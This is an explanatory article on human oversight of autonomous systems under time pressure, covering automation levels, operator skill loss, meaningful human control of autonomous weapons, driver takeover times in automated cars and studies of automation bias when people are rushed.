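# Human oversight interfaces for autonomous systems under time pressure

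## Supervising machines that act faster than people

In human oversight of an autonomous system, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to correct or stop it. People oversee driverless cars, drones, factory robots, weapons and software agents this way. How much they can see and change depends on the interface, meaning the displays, alarms and controls between person and machine, and the rules for which of them acts first. Many of these machines act within seconds, and some within thousandths of a second, so an interface can give a person full formal authority but no time to use it.

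Suppose an armed drone has selected a target and will fire in 30 seconds unless its operator objects, a kind of veto that experimenters have tested. The operator has to notice the alert, drop any other task and find the right image. They have to work out what the software took for a target, check whether civilians are nearby, judge where everyone will be when the weapon lands, then decide and press the right control. The response window, which driving research calls the time budget, is the time between the alert and the last moment at which the person's action can still change the outcome. If a command takes two seconds to reach the drone by radio, the window here is 28 seconds, and an operator who needs six of them to notice the alert has 22 left for looking and thinking.

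In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person monitors it and steps in from time to time. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In one laboratory system of that period, a person could teach an arm to unscrew a nut, let it work alone, and take over by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. Taking over caused problems because by then the position of the stick no longer matched that of the arm.

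To use the window well, the drone operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, the operator sees a vehicle on the screen, recognises it as an ambulance and realises that it will be beside the target when the missile arrives. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, undermines situation awareness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other work. With a veto, the bias is also hard to detect from outside, because operators do nothing both when they have checked the target and agreed and when they have never looked.

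### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a list that grades how a person and a computer can share a decision.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
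| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without the person |

Levels 5 to 7 matter most for supervision under time pressure. Level 5 is approval mode, which the older literature calls management by consent: the machine acts only after the person agrees. Level 6 is veto mode, or management by exception: the machine acts unless the person objects in time. At level 7 the person learns of the action only afterward and can only deal with the consequences.

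The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters in practice when the person is distracted, unsure or slow. If a drone operator hesitates, a level 5 drone holds its fire, whether or not the shot was justified, while a level 6 drone fires. Neither default is safe everywhere, since a ship's defence system that waits for approval while a missile approaches may wait too long. A short enough window for objections also turns level 6 into level 7. If the drone gave its operator one second to object, the manual could still describe a veto, but in practice the operator would find out after the drone had fired.

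The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki and his colleagues found in 1998 that the list of automation levels had a gap between levels 6 and 7. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), adds a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it. The person cannot veto the action, but the warning keeps it from surprising them.

Researchers disagree about how much the list helps a designer. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, say the underlying model has "questionable predictive value" and doubt that such scales help in designing highly automated systems. Sheridan and Verplank never intended the list as a design guide, and it is safer to treat it as a vocabulary. A designer who knows that a drone runs at level 6 knows who acts first, but can't tell from the level alone how often the operator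 will catch a mistake. That also depends on the length of the window, the display and what the operator was doing before the alert. Another drawback of a single scale is that it implies each gain in automation must reduce the person's control, when a good stop button can add control to a machine that is already fully automatic.

### What automation leaves to the person

An automated system at any level still needs someone to handle the cases it cannot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses mainly industrial plants with some examples from cockpits, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation undermines the preparation for both tasks.

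Operators lose manual skill first. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a plant may handle it like a novice when they have to take over. Something is usually wrong with the plant at that point, so the job takes more skill than normal operation did.

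Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would not have.

Her observation about timing applies most directly to the drone. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in quickly, like the drone operator with half a minute, has no such period and can act only on minimum information.

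Bainbridge also gave an early description of the trade-off between speed and control. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and consider more factors, so no person can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if the designers introduced the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task. A person can follow the decisions in detail only if the computer works by methods and at a speed the person can understand, even where this is not the most efficient way to run the process.

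In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a process whose failures unfold within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response and cannot rely on the operator. If nobody can provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When failures are somewhat slower, people can gain time with responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training.

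The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its claims about skill and memory are well grounded, but they do not show that supervisors always fail, and later research is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and many in which people relied on wrong output or overrode correct output.

### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when a person who has been monitoring an automated system suddenly has to run it. One cause is lost skill. Another is lost situation awareness, which can happen within a single shift.

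Someone who controls a process by hand checks its readings to decide what to do next, and then sees how the process responds. Someone who only monitors an automated process has neither that reason to look nor that feedback. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

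When an alert comes, a person who has only been monitoring the system must spend part of the response time rebuilding an understanding of the situation that someone in active control would already have. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a standard example. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been monitoring a steady cruise had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later.

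One proposed remedy is to use intermediate levels of automation, which leave operators part of the work to keep them involved and therefore aware of the situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a fast-changing control task between a person and a computer. Sharing the work slows the system wherever the machine has to wait for the person.

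### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening in it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it, creating an illusion of control.

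Sterz and colleagues set out what the person needs. Their account has four conditions:

- Causal power: the person's action can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access, or access to relevant knowledge: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what they could do about it and what would follow. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
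- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their proper weight.

On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. A drone operator who has too little time to understand the target would therefore be not only ineffective but also not responsible for the strike, even if the log shows that they were on duty and did not object.

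As the time to intervene shrinks, operators lose causal power. When an override is available for only a split second, the operator may be unable to press the button at all. Operators usually lose access to knowledge sooner, because finding out whether to press a button takes longer than pressing it. An operator with three seconds may still be able to stop a drone but not know whether stopping it is right.

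Self-control is a harder case, and Sterz and colleagues do not list time pressure among the things that harm it. They describe a supervisor who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and presses the stop button by reflex. They consider this a real decision made under self-control, though they concede in a footnote that it could be called an instinctive jolt. The example supports their view because stopping is almost certainly right when a robot is about to hit someone. The drone operator cannot rely on reflex to tell a lawful target from a mistaken one.

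Short response windows also threaten self-control during the long wait before an alert. If an alert may come at any moment and allows only seconds to respond, the supervisor has to stay ready for hours. Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

Supervisors' intentions depend less on time pressure, but an interface can affect them too. For example, supervisors who know they must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass.

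The paper leaves open how much of each condition is enough. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and keeps words like "sufficient" deliberately vague, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of oversight. That is reasonable for a general definition, but a designer cannot determine from the definition alone whether 30 seconds is enough.

### Meaningful human control

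Diplomats and philosophers have argued over much the same question under the name "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The term still has no universally accepted definition.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018. It has two conditions, which are summarised in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025). The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow human reasons and intentions. The tracing condition requires at least one person who can control the system and who bears moral responsibility for what it does. Neither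 condition requires a person to be operating the system at the moment it acts. A drone that fires on an ambulance which no commander had reason to attack fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody involved could control it and answer for the strike.

Proposals differ on how people should control autonomous weapons. Calvert reviews "boxed autonomy", in which people confine a weapon to set limits in advance, and "supervised autonomy", in which they monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary. He also discusses the view that control is spread across the whole chain of military decisions and need not include a direct link to the weapon. This approach is attractive for very fast weapons because people make the important choices before the response window opens. The objection is that conditions change after planning ends; for example, an ambulance can enter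 the area where the weapon is allowed to operate. Another formulation in Calvert's review therefore requires "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention", but leaves whoever applies it to decide how many seconds count as timely.

Governments disagree about how to describe human oversight of autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's draft of 18 December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, lists Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among its supporters, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026),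 the United States rejected "human control" altogether in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". American delegates had argued that existing law does not require such fixed wording and that it could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice of term as secondary to its content, and calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. But the choice between "care" and "control" could matter a good deal for an operator with seconds to act. Someone with two seconds and good intentions might meet a standard of care, while a standard of control also depends on whether they could have stopped the weapon.

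The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other states blocked the mandate under the consensus rule, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

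## How long a person needs to respond, and how long the system gives

Much of the evidence on response windows comes from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves on some roads while the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film. When the car meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The driver then has much the same problem as the drone operator with 30 seconds to object, but usually has less time. Researchers can stage takeover requests many times in a driving simulator and time each step.

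### From the alert to the first considered input

Suppose a driver is playing a game on her phone when the car beeps. She has to notice the beep and recognise it as a request to drive. She has to stop the game, put the phone somewhere and bring her hands and feet back to the controls. She has to look at the road, work out why the car is handing back control, decide whether to brake or steer, and then do it.

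*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides this process into perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting the hands and feet into position, and acting. The steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard. In one experiment the paper describes, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request, especially when their arms had far to travel.

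Takeover time is the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, some measure to the first visible sign of the driver physically re-engaging, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others measure to the first conscious input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its range.

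The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same driver. Drivers get their hands back to the wheel in about the same time in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so the first measure is a poor guide to how hard the situation was to understand. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer the second. Its thresholds are still a rough proxy for conscious control, because a startled driver who jerks the wheel by five degrees also counts as having taken over.

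A simulator study for the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) shows that people can take control of a car before they understand the situation around them. The researchers analysed 87 people at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, who read magazines, solved puzzles, ate, drank or used a phone while a simulated car drove along a motorway. When asked to take over, they were to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. They took about three to five seconds on average, but many had not finished with the other task. At UCL, only 12% of those playing Tetris on a handheld phone stopped completely and put it away. Some people drove with a pen still in their hand or kept glancing at a game that was still playing music, and few participants checked their mirrors.

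At Loughborough, 83% of participants put the handheld phone away. Participants there had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, whereas those at UCL could take control with any input to the wheel or pedals. Having to speak may have prompted people to finish what they were doing, but the Loughborough group had only 24 members, and the simulators also differed.

Becoming aware of the surrounding traffic takes longer than any of these movements. The Department for Transport study cites a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of viewing to place the vehicles well, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. A driver has to know whether the next lane is free and how fast any vehicle in it is approaching to change lanes safely, but she can brake behind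 a slowing car with a less complete picture.

### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, in the broadest statistical summary of takeover times up to 2018. The average was 2.72 seconds. The studies yielded 520 averages, each for a group of people under one set of conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

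To find out what causes the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which holds most other things constant.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long response window rather than a short one | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s longer |
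| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s shorter |
| A takeover request rather than none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 s shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers also respond faster to requests they can hear or feel than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect, even though several of the studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

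People take longer to take over when the system gives them more time. This effect matters most for design because it means engineers cannot measure takeover time once and treat it as a fixed human limit. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of about two seconds with a four-second window and three seconds with a seven-second window. Drivers use some of the extra second to check mirrors and adjust the seat. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a separate review of 36 simulator papers, found the same pattern.

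In several experiments, drivers given little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A fast response can therefore mean that the driver had too little time. If a manufacturer gave drivers less time and their average takeover time fell from three seconds to two, that would not show that they needed only two seconds.

The 2.72-second average probably also understates how long drivers need to respond. It excludes people who did not respond before the simulated collision. Most of the studies tested each participant more than once, and people respond about a second faster the second time. But an owner whose car has driven itself for months without trouble may be facing their first takeover request.

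### Simulators and test drivers

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compared the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for the road tests, with individual manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Drivers may respond more slowly in simulators because they feel less urgency when nobody can die, but the comparison also involves drivers doing different things. According to Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the reports came from field tests of autonomous vehicles in California. Test drivers are there to supervise the car, so they are likely to be watching the road when something goes wrong, whereas many simulator participants were reading or playing games. The figure of 1.14 seconds is therefore good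 evidence about alert supervisors who expect trouble, but poor evidence about a commuter watching a film.

The type of simulator may also affect takeover times, though the reviews disagree. Soares and colleagues found shorter times in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, which adjusts for several conditions at once, the realism of the simulator made no significant difference. Drivers in the simple experiments may have responded faster because they had less to do, rather than because the simulators were basic.

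### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer, so a time window based on the average driver is too short for a large share of drivers.

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Assume that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Take the mean of 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues and assume a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds between individuals, which lies within the range of 0.8 to 1.84 seconds in the examples that Liang and colleagues list. The bell curve of logarithms then has a variance of

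σ² = ln(1 + 1.4²/2.72²) ≈ 0.235, so σ ≈ 0.485,

and a centre of

μ = ln(2.72) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.883.

The share of people who have not responded within *w* seconds is the area under the standard normal curve above (ln *w* − μ)/σ. For a four-second window this value is about 1.04, so 15% of people do not respond in time. The share falls to about 3% for six seconds and 0.2% for ten. Half of the people respond within 2.4 seconds, so a designer who tried the system on a few colleagues could easily conclude that four seconds was enough.

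Even 0.2% is a lot when requests are common. If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 requests a day, nearly 20 would get no response within ten seconds.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. In the Department for Transport study, people at UCL who had been reading a magazine took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.39. With those figures, the same formula gives about 6% of them taking longer than ten seconds. This is only a rough estimate, because the times in that study often clustered around two or three values. Some participants did take longer than ten seconds, and the slowest, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds.

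A smooth curve also cannot account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that such extreme cases may cause accidents, and that their analysis cannot establish which time window is safe.

### The buffer after the first input

In the calculation above, a response counts as successful if it begins before the window closes. But a driver who would reach an obstacle at ten seconds and first touches the brake at 9.9 will still hit it, because she needs time to finish braking or changing lanes.

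Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, build this into a formula:

response window = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left in the window after the driver's predicted takeover time. Earlier researchers measured a similar quantity after the event by subtracting the driver's actual takeover time from the window. Liang and colleagues instead have the designer choose the buffer beforehand. It gives the driver time to steady the car and allows for errors in the prediction.

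In one experiment in their review, which tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, four was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. If drivers in the lognormal example need four seconds after their first input, a ten-second window leaves six seconds to make that input, and about 3% of people would miss that deadline instead of 0.2%. A seven-second window, a common choice in experiments, leaves three seconds, and about a third of people would miss that deadline. These figures combine results from different experiments, so they illustrate how the buffer works but do not predict crash rates.

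Liang and colleagues also estimated a typical buffer from the windows that other researchers had recommended in ten studies. It averaged six seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But in eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended the longest window they had tested or an even longer one. The six-second average therefore depends partly on which windows researchers tested, and testing longer ones might have raised it.

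Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, in which they are poor when the response window is shorter than the driver needs, improve as it lengthens, and decline gently once it is longer than necessary. The rising half of the curve has good support. Drivers with very short windows overreact or crash, and those with more time drive more steadily.

The evidence for the decline is thinner, and much of it concerns comfort. Liang and colleagues count drivers' experience as part of the outcome, and they say that at long windows safety levels off while the takeover becomes inefficient and annoying. A long window could be dangerous because a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to her film. Researchers have not established how often this happens or how long the window has to be before it does. One study in the review accepted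 a window of ten seconds after testing windows of up to a minute, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The curve is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for simulator experiments to measure it.

A response window that is a few seconds too short is worse than one that is a few seconds too long. Some drivers will crash if they have too little time, while most lose only a little comfort if they have too much. Designers therefore have reason to choose a generous window when the car's sensors reach far enough ahead.

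### Fixed and adaptive windows

A fixed window gives every driver the same number of seconds in every situation. It is easy to test and explain, and drivers can learn what to expect, but no single length suits all roads. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* compared seven seconds with windows of four to six seconds and found seven suitable in only two of three scenarios. Giving drivers extra visual information also lengthened their takeover time, so a designer who adds an explanatory picture has to lengthen the window. In the literature that Liang and colleagues reviewed, recommended windows range from 5 to 15 seconds.

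If the car keeps its speed, the time the driver has to respond is the distance to the obstacle or boundary divided by that speed. A car that detects roadworks 250 metres ahead can give its driver about 11 seconds at 80 km/h but only about seven at 130 km/h. The car can gain time by slowing down. Zhang and colleagues recommend gaining it with longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles.

With an adaptive window, the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation, adds a buffer, and times its request accordingly. A driver watching the road might get seven seconds, while one reading a magazine in heavy traffic might get 14.

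The car could base its prediction on several kinds of data. Radar and other outside sensors show how complicated the traffic is, and steering and pedal sensors show whether the driver is ready to act. Liang and colleagues rate both as well validated. A camera can detect that the driver is looking away, which predicts a slow response, but it works less well in poor light or with a blocked view. Wearable devices might reveal a driver's mental state through heart rate, though movement disturbs the signal. A driver's past record may also help, because in the Department for Transport study the long response times at UCL tended to come from the same people across different activities. However, a past record doesn't account for temporary conditions such as a bad night's sleep.

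Any error in the predicted takeover time changes the window by the same amount. Suppose the car predicts three seconds and adds a four-second buffer, for a window of seven. If the driver needs six seconds to take over, she has one second left to brake or steer. A correct prediction would have given her a ten-second window, leaving four seconds. Statistical models also tend to make predictions for unusual cases that are too close to the average, so the slow drivers whom the adaptive window was meant to help are likely to lose the most time.

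Response time is also hard to predict because people take longer when they have more time. A model trained on drivers who had seven seconds to respond may underestimate how long the same drivers will take with 12. Drivers use some of the extra time before their first input, so only the rest adds to the buffer.

An adaptive system can also remove protection that a fixed window provided. If every driver gets ten seconds to respond, a driver who is usually quick has time to spare on days when she is slow. A system that learns she is quick and cuts her window to six seconds takes away four seconds of that spare time. Setting a minimum window, regardless of what the system predicts, would limit this loss.

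Liang restricts adapting the takeover window to planned takeovers with low urgency, such as the end of a motorway zone, a construction site or severe weather ahead. When a vehicle in front brakes suddenly or an obstacle enters the lane, the car has no extra time to give the driver and must respond automatically. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument about failures that unfold within seconds.

Adaptive windows would also complicate blame after a crash. If the window was too short, the driver can argue that the manufacturer didn't give her enough time to respond. If it was long, the manufacturer can argue that she was negligent, and she can reply that routinely long warnings made her complacent. Liang and colleagues expect such disputes to depend on recorded data, which would have to include both the response time the car predicted and the time the driver took.

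### What the rules require

United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorways and similar roads without the driver watching. According to the Department for Transport study, the driver has at least ten seconds to take control after a request, and the car stops itself if they don't. Liang reports that Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers ten seconds.

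The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. A car covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at the old limit and about 360 at the new one. At the new limit, a car that doesn't slow down must detect a problem more than twice as far away to give the driver the same time.

Ten seconds is longer than the average takeover time. It leaves more than seven seconds after a typical first input, which exceeds both the four-second buffer that kept collisions at an acceptable level in one experiment and the six-second average that Liang and colleagues calculated. But it may be too short for the slowest drivers, and for people to reconstruct the traffic around them, which took 7 to 20 seconds or more. The Department for Transport study concluded that its participants varied enough to raise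 concerns about whether ten seconds is adequate. Many respondents to an earlier British government consultation had the same doubt, and some wanted drivers to keep their eyes on the road. The UK's law commissions decided against requiring this because a self-driving car would have little appeal if its user had to watch the road.

The automatic stop makes ten seconds more defensible, because a driver who responds late does not necessarily crash. It does little for a driver who responds before she is ready. If she grabs the wheel after three seconds with her phone still in her other hand, she has met the deadline and the car is no longer responsible for driving. The regulation requires the car's own screens to suspend films and other activities when the request begins. But the car cannot pause a game on the driver's phone, and phones were the items that participants in the British study most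 often failed to put away. Requiring the car to also check whether the driver had looked at the road and put the phone down would come closer to measuring readiness.

Newer rules may rely less on fixed numbers. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts depend more on manufacturers' safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The regulation for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

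If authorities judge response windows by this approach, a manufacturer could justify different windows for different roads, including adaptive windows. Besides an average takeover time, it would need evidence about how long its slowest drivers take to respond and what people understand when they take control. Monitoring cars in use could supply some of that evidence, because it would record ordinary owners' first takeovers, which are hard to reproduce in simulators.

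## What time pressure does to human judgement of machine output

When a car issues a takeover request, the driver gets the whole task back. In many other kinds of supervision, the machine keeps the task and produces an answer, such as "this vehicle is a target" or "these two photographs show the same person", and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Checking the answer against the evidence takes much longer than trusting it, so a shorter response window makes people more likely to accept it unchecked.

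### Looking less and leaning more

People who are short of time gather less evidence of their own. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image and used their mouse movements to track where they looked. People searched less under time pressure, and also when they had a highly reliable automated aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was there when they worked without the aid, but not when they had it, because they followed it without checking thoroughly.

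Anchoring also plays a part. People who see an answer tend to start from it and adjust, and they may stop adjusting sooner when they are rushed. One simple model treats the final judgement as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × machine's estimate.

Someone with a *w* of 0 ignores the machine, and someone with a *w* of 1 copies it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, fitted a model of this kind to the judgements of 28 pathology professionals, who estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 60%, the higher weight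 moves the final answer from about 36% to about 39%.

The shift under time pressure is modest, but it may matter most when the machine is badly wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a pathologist's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, but the estimate made with the AI was on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. The unaided round also always came first, so some of the changes may have occurred because people are often inconsistent when they judge the same image twice.

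Relying on a machine can be sensible when time is short. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when rushed. This greater dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. A supervisor is needed mainly when the machine is wrong, so the important question is whether rushed people also accept more of its mistakes.

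### The face-matching experiment

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 members of the American public. Participants saw 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and had to decide whether each pair showed one person or two. They gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. Only their viewing time was limited; they could take as long as they liked to respond. They could not see the faces again after reading the verdict.

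The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants so.

| Viewing time | First answer correct* | Final answer correct | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

*Calculated from the published averages.

The aid helped most when people had the least time, adding about 15 percentage points at two seconds and 12 at ten. People also changed their answers more often at two seconds.

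Hua and colleagues point out that this increase in reliance is partly due to weaker first answers. People who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate machine, so they have more chances to switch to its answer. By a rough calculation from the published figures, first answers conflicted with the system on about 36% of trials at two seconds and 32% at ten, and people switched in just under half of those conflicts at both speeds. Rushed people made more mistakes for the machine to correct, but they may not have been much more willing to defer to it.

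When the system was wrong, its verdict made people less accurate at every time limit. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The researchers had predicted that rushed people would accept more of the system's errors, but the differences between time limits were not statistically significant.

This is a weak test because each participant saw only two machine errors at each viewing time. A person's score on them could only be 0, 50 or 100%, so the scores were noisy. An earlier run with different faces had also produced a pattern in the predicted direction without reaching significance, perhaps because people found those faces too easy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice.

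People's confidence in their first answer had a much clearer effect. Those who had only guessed switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt definite about their answer switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases, so they followed less bad advice but also less good advice.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

If the machine's answer acts as an anchor, it should matter whether people see it before or after they have formed a view. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (preprint 2023, conference 2024). Participants solved logic puzzles, using a list of rules to choose the best medicine for a sick alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. An inferior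 medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone scored 70%.

One group of participants saw the recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. A second group answered first and could revise after seeing the recommendation. A third got a random mix of advice before, advice after and no advice, and a fourth never got any. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, although people could keep working after it ran out.

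In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it. Each cell gives the untimed result first, then the timed one.

| Condition | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No advice | 58%, 59% | 63, 41 | – |
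| Advice before | 74%, 72% | 48, 39 | 51%, 56% |
| Advice after | 75%, 75% | 65, 56 | 37%, 42% |
| Mixture | 70%, 65% | 61, 44 | 59%, 65% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No advice | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice before | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice after | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| Mixture | 73%, 73% | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

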